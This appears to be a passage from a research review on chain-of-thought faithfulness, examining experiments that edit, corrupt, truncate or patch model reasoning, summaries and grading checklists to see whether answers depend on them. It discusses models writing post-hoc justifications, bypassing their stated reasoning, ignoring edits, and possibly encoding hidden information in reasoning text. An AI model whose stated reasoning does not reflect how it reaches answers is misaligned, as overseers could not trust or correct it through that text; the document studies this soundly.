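| Nouns and numbers | 150 | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| The first 15 nouns and numbers | 20 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The lower rows are weak evidence about wording, because a problem without its verbs is often impossible to solve. The second row is more relevant because it keeps every noun, main verb and number, and GPT-4o still lost 15 points. That drop mixes several effects, since the filter removes words such as "than" and "before", which can determine the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the models also had less room to work in. Six of the eight models did worse at this level. The two Claude models did slightly better, but from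 very low starting scores.

Those low starting points may be more instructive than the filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on the full problems with a neutral system prompt, and 95.1% with the same length limit and a system prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 36.2% to 97.1%. Some of the difference may come from how the scoring program extracted answers from the text rather than from better reasoning. But the difference is much larger than any gain in the personality experiment, even though the new prompt added no information about the problems.

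Adeyemi and colleagues also found that leaving out the small words shortened prompts by about 15 tokens on average over five sets of questions, but GPT-5.4 wrote 18 more tokens per answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 more. A changed prompt can thus change a model's reasoning as well as its answer, which is another reason not to treat a run on a summary as a replay of the run that produced the summary.

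The summary-only condition mixes the same two effects. Lost detail would lower r, while a more convenient form would raise it, and the experiment measures only the net result. Predictions were slightly less accurate from the summary than from the scores, but the summaries may have lost more information than this small drop suggests.

Extra length is easier to rule out as a cause of improvement. Leviathan and colleagues padded each prompt with full stops to the length of two copies, told the models to ignore the padding, and found no gain. Adeyemi and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant padding made reasoning worse. Length may therefore hide part of a summary's benefit instead of producing it. However, a row of full stops is unusual text, and irrelevant prose might have a different effect.

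The instructions that introduce the summary can also affect the answers. In the combined condition, Liu and colleagues told the models to use all the available information. Such an instruction might make a model answer more carefully, or stay closer to one consistent character, whatever the summary contained. Even a small instruction can change results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) describes a side experiment in which models judged whether the writer of social media posts was depressed. The prompt already asked for only yes or no. Adding a line that repeated this request, with no new information about the writer, improved the results of some Mistral-based models by more than 10% and those of most others by about 1–2%, while two models got worse. With 1,000 samples, a change of 1–2% may be little more than noise, and the larger gains may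 come partly from answers that were easier to score.

### Answers that leak into the summary

The personality experiment has a more specific problem, target leakage. The summaries come from traces in which the models were already predicting the target questionnaires, so a summary that looks like a description of personality can pass a conclusion about the target from the first run to the second. Liu and colleagues' example mentions "risk perception", the subject of one of the nine questionnaires.

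The instructions for extracting the summaries did little to prevent it. They told the model to look for words such as "in summary" and "overall", and to copy every summary description of the person verbatim. They didn't tell it to leave out statements about the target questionnaire or to stop where the predictions began. A trace might end "Overall, this is someone who worries constantly and finds it hard to relax", which is a fair description of a person but also nearly an answer to an anxiety questionnaire.

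How serious this is depends on how summaries were matched to questionnaires, which Liu and colleagues don't state. The caption to their flow chart describes the summary in a trace as the basis for predicting the outcome, which suggests that a summary from the trace on risk went into the prompt for the questionnaire on risk. If each person instead had one summary for all nine questionnaires, leakage would mainly affect the questionnaire that summary came from.

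With matched summaries, the high score in the summary-only condition would be much less surprising, because a model can get close to its earlier predictions by reading its earlier conclusions. The gain in the combined condition would have a simple explanation as well. The model would have the scores, from which it can make a fresh prediction, and the gist of a previous prediction. Averaging two imperfect predictions usually gives a better one. If both are equally accurate, vary by the same amount and correlate with each other at ρ, the average has a correlation with the real scores of

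r(average) = r × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

The mean for the scores alone is 0.408. Averaging two attempts that correlate at 0.91 would raise it to 0.418, which would account for the entire average gain. DeepSeek's larger gain would require a correlation of about 0.75, and Claude's would require one of 0.97. None of these correlations is implausible for two runs of the same model on the same person. A researcher could easily check this by running the scores-only prompt twice and averaging the predictions, without any summary.

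A second check is to use summaries from one questionnaire to predict another, for example by predicting resilience with a summary from a trace about stress. Nine questionnaires give 81 combinations, nine of which pair a summary with its own questionnaire. If summaries help only in those nine, leakage is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that a model reasoning about risk may legitimately write more about worry than about imagination. Distinguishing a relevant selection of traits from a leaked conclusion requires editing the summaries.

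### A proposal for a better experiment

The design that follows is a proposal, and its predictions come from argument and not from data. It keeps the personality task and the 20 scores, and varies only the text that comes after them. The baseline has no added text. Every other condition adds one of these:

- the model's own summary of the person;
- the same model's summary of a different person, from a trace on the same questionnaire;
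- the 20 scores again, word for word;
- a template that states the person's average on each of the five traits, such as "Neuroticism: 4.2 out of 5, high";
- a summary of the same person by another model;
- neutral prose of the same length, such as a description of a railway station;
- the model's own summary without any statement that gives or implies an answer to the target questionnaire;
- the model's own summary with one trait reversed, so that "prone to worry" becomes "rarely worried", but with any statements about the target left as they were.

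The same introductory sentence comes before each text, so it can't explain a difference in results. The neutral prose is also tested without the introduction, which separates the effect of the introduction from the effect of length.

The table shows the change in r, compared with the scores alone, that each explanation predicts if only that explanation applies. "Trait combinations" is closest to Liu and colleagues' explanation that the summary helps because it states how the person's traits interact.

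| Text added to the scores | Second reading | Plainer wording | Extra length | Introduction | Target leakage | Trait combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own summary | gain | gain | gain | gain | gain | gain |
| Another person's summary | no gain | loss | gain | gain | loss | loss |
| Scores repeated | gain | no gain | gain | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Template of trait averages | gain | gain | gain | gain | no gain | no gain |
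| Another model's summary | gain | gain | gain | gain | gain | gain |
| Neutral text, with introduction | no gain | no gain | gain | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Neutral text, without introduction | no gain | no gain | gain | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Own summary, target statements removed | gain | gain | gain | gain | no gain | gain |
| Own summary, one trait reversed | no gain | loss | gain | gain | gain | loss |

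All six explanations predict the gain in the first row, the only row for which Liu and colleagues have results. In the other rows, the predictions differ enough to tell the explanations apart.

Giving the model a summary of another person tests whether the content matters at all. This works best if the two people have very different profiles. If the model relies on the summary, its predictions should move towards the real answers of the person described, which is more informative than a fall in r. The template is the hardest test of the claim about trait combinations, because a few lines of code can produce it. If it helps as much as the model's own summary, there's no need to suppose that the model discovered anything about how the traits interact.

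Giving a model another model's summary tests whether its own summary has any special value for it. If both summaries work equally well, the benefit comes from their content and not from any link to the model's earlier reasoning. If the model does better with its own summary, the reason could be the familiar style, so the result would not prove that the model relied on the summary in the first run.

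Removing the target statements shortens the summary, so a control version should lose the same number of words from elsewhere. The editors should not see the person's real answers, because they might then remove the statements that happen to be right. In the reversed version, the summary contradicts the scores, and the model may rely on it less if it detects the contradiction. The result would then understate how much the model relies on a summary that matches the scores. To gauge the size of the shift, the researcher can also reverse both the summary and the scores on that trait, then divide the shift from reversing the summary alone by the shift from reversing both.

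Real results would probably mix several explanations, so the size of each effect matters more than its sign. Suppose neutral text changed r by −0.002, repeated scores by +0.004, the template by +0.009 and the model's own summary by +0.010 (all invented). The summary would help, but the template, which uses only five averages, would provide nine tenths of the same benefit. Reporting only the summary's gain over the scores with no added text would be accurate but misleading.

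Differences this small need precise measurement. With 816 people and two sets of predictions that correlate at 0.9 with each other and at about 0.42 with the real scores, the difference between their correlations with the real scores has a standard error of about 0.014 on one subscale. Averaging over some 20 subscales could reduce this to about 0.003 if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Three of the five gains that Liu and colleagues report are 0.003. The experiment would therefore need several runs per person and the same people in every condition, including those for whom a trace contains no summary. Resampling the participants would then give a confidence interval for each difference.

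Even a clear result would show only how a model uses a summary that someone gives it. If reversing a trait changed the predictions a lot, that would show that the model uses such text, though perhaps only because the prompt told it to. To learn whether the original prediction depended on the original summary, the researcher has to stop the model during that run once it has written the summary, change the summary's words, and let the model continue.

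## Editing rubrics, checklists and traces to see whether the answer follows

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 openly available models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model wrote a structured intermediate step, such as a completed marking checklist, and then an answer. The researchers edited the step, left the input unchanged, and had the model answer again. People who build systems around such structures expect to control them through these edits. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one line of a model's checklist wants to change that line and get a new grade.

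It is usually hard to know how much an edit should change an answer. Changing "prone to worry" to "rarely worried" in a personality summary ought to lower the predicted anxiety, but nobody knows by how much. Somov and colleagues therefore chose four benchmarks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate step, so every edit implies one correct new answer:

- RiceChem has 1,233 cases in which a model grades a student's chemistry answer. The model marks each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.
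- AVeriTeC has 178 claims to fact-check. The model answers between one and seven yes-or-no questions, which determine the verdict.
- TabFact has 1,252 statements about tables. The model writes a database-style query, and the result of the query is the verdict.
- CRUXEval has 788 short Python functions. The model lists the value of each variable line by line, then gives the function's output.

### A grade that changes from 7 to 6

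One RiceChem question asks why each further electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. Qwen 3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item from true to false, the one on whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. With six items still true, the model gave a new grade of 6.

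The researchers placed the edited checklist in the model's own response, up to the words "Final grade", so the model only had to continue with a number. If they had put back the original checklist, the model would have been in almost exactly the same state as in its first run, so the edit is nearly the only difference between the two runs, unlike in the pasted-summary test.

Somov and colleagues define two scores. Let C be the fixed rule, m the model's own intermediate step, y the model's own answer, m\* the edited step, and y\* the answer that follows m\*.

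F_ID = share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

F_ID measures whether the answer agrees with the model's own intermediate step before any edit. F_Strong also requires the answer to agree with the edited step after the edit. The silicon case counts towards both, but if the model had kept its grade of 7, the case would have counted only towards F_ID.

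For another student, the model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues write that this checklist supports a 6, but under the counting rule in their prompt it implies a 4. When they replaced it with the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model followed the correction and changed its grade to 2. The case still can't count towards F_Strong because the first grade didn't match the first checklist.

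### Results across the benchmarks

The table shows averages over the 12 models. The last column divides F_Strong by F_ID, which gives the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent after the edit.

| Benchmark | F_ID | F_Strong | Share still consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 72% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 65% |
| TabFact (tables) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 75% |
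| CRUXEval (code) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 49% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap between the two scores of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. The gap is only 7 points on TabFact, but F_ID is so low there that the gap couldn't be much larger. Part of that low score may be due to formatting. Llama 3.2 3B had zero accuracy on TabFact, where guessing between true and false would get about half the answers right, so the scoring program probably couldn't read its answers.

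Qwen3-235B, the biggest model in the study, had the largest gap, with an F_ID of 0.74 on code and an F_Strong of 0.16. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y, and returns twice y. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. An edit changes the trace to y = 7, which implies an output of 14. But the function and the 3 are still in the prompt, so a model that can run this short program in a single step will get 8 without using the trace.

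Among the Qwen models, the gap on code grew from 13 points for the smallest to 58 for the largest, though not steadily. Large models don't always have such large gaps, since Llama 3.1 70B had an F_ID of 0.60 and an F_Strong of 0.43. In grading, where the grade is hard to guess without counting the checklist items, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. In fact-checking, the checklist seems to have lowered accuracy. Eleven models averaged 82% without one and 61% when they had to write one first.

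The researchers introduced an error if a model's intermediate step was correct, which they call a counterfactual edit, and corrected the step if it was wrong. Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, although the two rates were nearly equal for fact-checking.

This is surprising, because a corrected step agrees with the input and an erroneous one conflicts with it. The most likely explanation is that researchers made the two kinds of edit on different inputs. They could make corrections only where the model had already failed, and those inputs were probably harder. The model also still had the input it had misread, and could misread it the same way again. A correction may also change several items at once, as it did for the second student, whereas the silicon edit changed one. A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of edit to the same inputs and change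 the same number of items.

### Ignoring an edit or failing to calculate with it

A model that fails to return a 6 for the edited silicon checklist may have ignored the edit, or it may have miscounted. To separate these, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the fixed rule. The model copies the checklist into a list of true and false values, and the tool counts them, so the model does no arithmetic. The model has passed on the edit if the list contains the edited value, and has ignored it if the list contains the original value.

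With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and benchmark. On fact-checking, it was at most 3 points for every model. For Qwen 3 8B without the tool, the paper reports a fact-checking gap of 63 points in its discussion but 41 in its main table, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Two small models still had large gaps in grading, 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B, perhaps because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

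The researchers conclude that much of the apparent failure came from difficulty with the calculation. But for code, they take the same improvement as confirmation that the models had bypassed the trace. The improvement alone can't show which explanation is right, because the tool both removes the calculation and turns the task into copying. A model that would have answered 8 by running the function itself can still copy "y = 7" into a tool call. The experiment does show that the models can find the edited values and pass them on, and that an edit reliably changes the result when a separate program applies the rule.

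The wrong answers would be more informative. After the silicon edit, a 7 suggests that the model kept its original grade, while a 5 suggests that it miscounted. Another check would be to give the model the edited checklist without the student's answer. If it counts correctly only without the student's answer, the bypass is interfering.

### Whether a model should follow a wrong edit

The edited silicon checklist is wrong, because the student did explain the relationship. In the standard prompt, the model is told to base the grade on the student's answer and isn't told that the checklist might be altered. A human grader who noticed the error could reasonably keep the 7, and so could a model, though the required format gives the model no way to point out the conflict. Keeping the 7 would be evidence that the grade doesn't depend on the checklist, but it wouldn't be a grading error.

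Somov and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would make models follow the edited step. One prompt told the model that someone might have altered the intermediate step and that this step should take priority over the input. A stronger version told the model to treat the step as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. They also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edit and the rejected one kept the original answer. The table gives F_Strong for these two models.

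| Benchmark | Qwen 8B, standard prompt | Qwen 8B, strongest prompt | Qwen 8B, trained | Llama 8B, standard prompt | Llama 8B, strongest prompt | Llama 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

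The researchers describe the effect of stronger prompts as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for these two models, but some larger models responded much more. On fact-checking, the strongest prompt raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 70B. Their earlier resistance may therefore have been partly a sensible response to an ambiguous request. On code, however, Qwen3-235B's score went from 0.16 to 0.14 under the same prompt, so it was failing to follow an explicit instruction, even if its answers were correct Python.

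Preference training worked best for Qwen 8B in grading. On fact-checking, it raised that model's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong didn't improve, so the model became more consistent without depending more on its checklist. Llama's gain on code is uncertain because its score varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 0.14).

Corrections don't raise the same dilemma, since following them also gives the right answer. A low success rate on corrections is therefore harder to excuse. It also matters more in practice, because a teacher edits a checklist mainly to fix mistakes.

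*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the conflict by editing the official mark scheme, which is part of the input, instead of the model's own checklist. It divided the change in the model's mark by the change the new scheme required, so the ideal ratio is 1. For an untrained Qwen3-8B, the ratio was off by 0.09 on average when the boundaries between mark bands shifted, and by 0.73 when the total number of points was rescaled. The best training method reduced the rescaling error only to 0.50. These figures leave out marks of zero, which no edit would change. The models seem to have stayed close to a familiar scale even when the new rule was legitimate, so a model that doesn't follow an edit isn't always resisting it for a good reason.

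### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues present their test as an application of Pearl's front-door criterion. Statisticians use this criterion to estimate the effect of X on Y without an experiment when, as *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains, the two may share hidden causes. They need a mediator M that meets three conditions, which *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) lists:

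- every causal path from X to Y passes through M;
- there is no back-door path from X to M, meaning no link through a common cause;
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The effect of setting X to x is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

For each value of M, the formula multiplies the probability that x leads to that value by the probability of the answer given that value, averaged over all inputs.

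The formula requires every path to pass through M, which rules out a bypass. But the model in this experiment still has X in its prompt when it answers, and the researchers are looking for a bypass. Suppose someone applies the formula anyway to the invented restaurant model, where half the reviews are positive and the summary almost always matches the review. The formula gives a 52% chance of a yes for a positive review (the average of 14% and 90%) and 48% for a negative one (the average of 10% and 86%). The estimated effect is therefore 4 points, while the true total effect is 80.

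The formula also needs data on different summaries of the same input, but Somov and colleagues turned off random sampling, so each input always produces the same intermediate step.

Their experiment is sound without the criterion, which only adds an assumption that their results contradict. They set M themselves and hold X fixed, so they can observe Y(x, m\*) directly instead of estimating it from ordinary runs.

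On two of the benchmarks, even a faithful model would need the input as well as the trace or query to reach the answer. The trace with y = 7 implies 14 only because the function doubles y, and a query has no result without its table. A model that uses the input directly when it answers is therefore not always taking a shortcut. In grading, however, the checklist alone determines the grade, so a researcher could remove the student's answer before the model gives its grade.

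### Training models to answer from their text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the input in this way. A model reads a question and writes some reasoning. The question is then gone from its context, and the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewards text that makes the correct answer more probable than it is when an untrained copy of the model works from its own reasoning:

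reward = ln P(answer | trained model's text) − ln P(answer | untrained model's text)

A further penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's style, which discourages secret codes.

This training reduced accuracy modestly. Over five sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.6%, compared with 70.2% for a version trained the same way but with the question still visible. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored 55.5% against 68.7%. On a set of school science questions, it did slightly better without the question (79.9% against 78.6%).

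Most of these traces could be 50 to 150 tokens long, so they weren't necessarily shorter than the questions. The method compresses more clearly in another task, where the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes at most 50, and predicts the next 100 from what it wrote. As one would expect, damaging the written text hurt these predictions more than it hurt those of a version that could still see the article.

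In this design the answer must depend on the text, because the model has no other information about the question when it answers. The text is therefore enough to produce the answer, but this doesn't show how the model reached it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the training penalises unusual text and limits its length. They also found that the traces helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, which is evidence against the traces being written in a secret code, although a trace that simply stated the answer would help other models too.

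In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a less drastic method that keeps the question in the context but stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question's tokens. Before applying this mask, they train the model to follow its reasoning. Some training examples pair a question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, and the model has to give that answer. Others add a misleading hint to the question or leave the question out, and the model still has to follow the reasoning.

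To measure the bypass, they keep the reasoning and replace the question with a different one. For Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the swap changed the answer in 35.8% of cases before their method and 0.2% after it, while accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.4%. Most of this drop came from the mask, which alone reduced the share of changed answers to 1.8%, compared with 23.0% for training alone. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the mask had to leave the statement being judged visible, and the share of changed answers rose from 38.2% to 48.0%.

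The mask also leaves open an indirect route from the question to the answer. The model could attend to the question while writing its reasoning, so the hidden states at the reasoning tokens can contain details of the question that aren't in the text. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the reasoning. For someone who reads or edits the text, it is still a bypass, because the answer may depend on those missing details.

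## Corrupting written reasoning, and how the answer line distorts the result

Most written reasoning, unlike a marking checklist, has no fixed rule for deriving the answer from it. Many researchers therefore corrupt the reasoning and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four tests of this sort in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The truncation test cuts the reasoning short and has the model answer immediately. The error-insertion test puts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. Both check whether the model had reached its answer beforehand and wrote the reasoning only to justify it, in which case the damage would not change the answer. The filler test replaces the reasoning with dots to check whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The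 paraphrase test rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning, to check whether the model encodes extra information in its choice of words.

Researchers also corrupt one part of a trace at a time to find which steps matter most. This can mislead them when one step states the answer.

### One sentence at the end of the solution

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, demonstrated this distortion using worked GSM8K solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-3B read each problem and its solution, then gave a final answer. Garcia corrupted every suitable step in the first, middle or last third of the solution, for instance by adding one to the numbers or changing plus to minus, then repeated the test without the answer line. The table gives the model's accuracy.

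| Part of the solution corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| First third | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Middle third | 0.970 | 0.897 |
| Last third | 0.210 | 0.920 |

Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.760 with the answer line and by 0.040 without it. The last third includes the answer line, so the corruption changes "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25", which the model probably copies. A researcher who saw only the results with the answer line would conclude that the model's answer depends entirely on the final steps. Without the answer line, the middle third matters most, though not by much.

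The comparison is imperfect. Garcia gives the sample for the 0.760 figure as 100 problems in some places and 300 in another. Garcia also replaced the missing answer line with a placeholder sentence, which can have effects of its own. One placeholder, a statement that the model would verify the computation, led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral placeholder, that model still got only 27% of the uncorrupted solutions right, against 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore compared the two formats on the 76 problems that the model solved in both. Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 0.974 with the answer line and 0.105 without it, but choosing problems by their results makes this weaker evidence.

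Other models mostly showed the same pattern. With the answer line removed, corrupting the solutions lowered accuracy by 0.030 instead of 0.630 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, and by 0.02 instead of 0.17 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode is an exception, although Garcia counts it as support. Corrupting its solutions had no effect with the answer line present and lowered accuracy by about 0.03 without it.

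Qwen 2.5-3B needed the written solution, even though it tolerated corruption of any one third, because it got only 6% of the problems right from the question alone. Garcia also made 60 problems whose solutions never state the answer at the end. On these, corrupting the first third reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.800 to 0.033, while corrupting the last third left it at 0.700. Garcia takes this as evidence that sensitivity follows the answer text. But the first third of these solutions contains the quantities needed to calculate the answer, not the answer itself, so the result seems to show that a model uses earlier reasoning when no later sentence makes it unnecessary.

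### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer line

In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives accuracy for two models.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line, and cites the small difference between the first two rows. But accuracy in those rows is already near its maximum, so good reasoning can hardly raise it. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 2% to 40%. Averaged over both conditions, the answer line has the larger effect on this model's accuracy, at 76.5 percentage points, but the reasoning still changes it by 21.5.

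Garcia tested more models on correct reasoning paired with a wrong answer line, and recorded how often each model gave the wrong answer in that line. Some runs used a plain wrong line and others a more strongly worded one.

| Model | Parameters | Followed a plain wrong line | Followed a stronger wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | not reported | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.59 | 1.00 |
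| Mistral | 7 billion | not reported | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | not reported | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.06 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | not reported | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.30 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.01 | not reported |

In Garcia's main comparison, the rate at which models follow a wrong answer line falls from 1.00 at 7 billion parameters to 0.300 at 14 billion and about 0.010 at 32 billion. These figures come from different model families and different wordings, and the 0.300 is for Phi-4 alone. Comparing only the Qwen 2.5 models given a plain wrong line is fairer, and the rate still falls steeply with size, from 0.59 to 0.06 to 0.01. The largest of these models got 94% of the problems right despite the wrong line, so it must have been working from the reasoning. The 1.00 also depends on counting an answer of −260 as following a line that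 gives 260. Without that allowance it drops to 0.30, although the model never gave the correct answer under either scoring rule.

The position of the wrong answer mattered a great deal. When Garcia moved it to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in only 2% of cases. The effect doesn't depend on unfamiliar text, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 69% of the time after reasoning it had written itself.

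In all these results, the model reads a finished solution. To study how a model writes one, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete solution. It therefore wasn't just justifying an answer it already had, even though it relies heavily on an answer line when given one.

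*The Last Word Often Wins* is a single-author preprint that tests models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models followed a wrong answer line less often, which suggests that much larger ones might rarely do so, but Garcia didn't test any. Garcia also claims that the answer line no longer distorts corruption tests at 32 billion parameters. However, the corruption results for that model cover only solutions without an answer line, so they can't show how much the line would have changed the results. The experiments also don't establish that the answer line distorted the results of Lanham and colleagues, because Garcia followed their general method but used different data and models.

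### Checks for reasoning and for summaries

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that corrupts reasoning:

- Ask the question without the reasoning. If the model does just as well, it may not need the reasoning, and damage to particular steps reveals little.
- Find out where the reasoning states the final answer, and report it.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

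If the reasoning states its answer in a fixed place, Garcia recommends repeating the whole test with that statement removed.

The same applies to a summary that already contains its conclusion. Suppose a model summarises a restaurant review as "The kitchen was slow, but the customer loved the soup. Overall, she would come back." A researcher changes the second sentence to "she would not come back", and the model's answer changes from yes to no. The model may have copied the answer from that sentence without using the description of the kitchen and soup. If the researcher instead reverses the description and the answer stays the same, the unchanged last sentence may have hidden the description's effect on the answer.

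The researcher should therefore vary the description and the conclusion separately, as in Garcia's second experiment, and also test the description alone. Personality summaries with leaked conclusions would need both checks, but the grading checklists are safer because they don't state the grade.

### The sentence at which the answer settles

Even in an undamaged trace, some of the reasoning may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after each sentence, closed the reasoning there, and added a phrase that forced the model to answer immediately. Let pᵢ be the probability of the model's most likely first answer token after i sentences. They define the commitment boundary i\* as the sentence that brings the largest rise in this confidence:

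i\* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Confidence usually rose abruptly. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43–68% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the problem set, while Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23%. Confidence then stayed high for the rest of the trace, even where the model wrote that it was checking or doubting its answer. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it.

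They also corrupted numbers on each side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changed numbers came after the boundary. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

This comparison can exaggerate how much the answer depends on the earlier text. When the researchers corrupted the later part, the model could still use the whole earlier part, but when they corrupted the earlier part, they removed everything after it. The boundary sentence may also be the first to state the answer, in which case corrupting numbers up to that point can change the stated answer directly, as in Garcia's experiment. Heavy corruption of the later part still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text does affect the answer when it contains enough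 errors.

The results cover only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and gained at least 0.5 in confidence from it, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the rest. The phrase that forces an answer may also make a model commit to one when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. The researchers warn that the later steps could serve other purposes, such as helping with follow-up questions.

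A summary sentence that begins "Overall, this person is prone to worry" may come near the end of a trace, after the prediction has settled. The summary could then be accurate without having contributed to the prediction. To check, a researcher could cut the trace just before the summary and again just after it. If the model already gives its final prediction at the first cut, the summary probably came too late to affect it.

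### Patching the reasoning tokens

Truncation and corruption change the text the model reads. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) kept the text and changed the hidden states at its tokens. For each question, they prepared one prompt with reasoning and one without, both ending in a reference answer. They replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, with states from the prompt without reasoning.

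If the answer depends on those states, its log-probability should fall. Call this fall Δcot, and count it as zero if the log-probability rises. Any patch can disrupt a model, so the researchers also patched an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, and averaged the result over several draws. This gives a control fall, Δctrl. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for a layer is

CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) / max(Δcot + Δctrl, 0.001)

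The index, CMI, ranges from 0 to 1, and the bypass is 1 − CMI. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patches lower it by 0.2, CMI is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5. CMI is set to zero if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001.

Falls of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, although the patch then hardly affects the answer. The index measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning tokens, and is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on them. If both falls are large and equal, the CMI is 0 and the bypass is 1, even though disrupting the reasoning does serious harm. This "bypass" therefore differs from the direct effect in mediation analysis.

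Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied the index to 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA. Its average over layers was highest for Phi-mini-MoE (0.123), followed by Phi-4-mini-reasoning (0.082). It was 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. In most models, only a few layers had an index above zero. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size, but the two Phi-4 models differ in too many ways for one comparison to establish this. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

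On 20 GSM8K problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from zero on five problems to 0.868 on another. The researchers interpret the zeros as cases in which the model wrote plausible reasoning without using it, but the reasoning in these prompts came from the dataset, not the model. The StrategyQA reasoning also came from the dataset and consisted of supporting facts and smaller questions. On a third set, about common misconceptions, the index was almost always near zero, but those prompts contained no reasoning, only the phrase "Let's think step by step".

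The index can also be low when a model does use the reasoning. The researchers point out that attention may move the relevant information to other tokens in an early layer, so that patching the reasoning tokens in later layers has no effect. The average over all layers will then be low.

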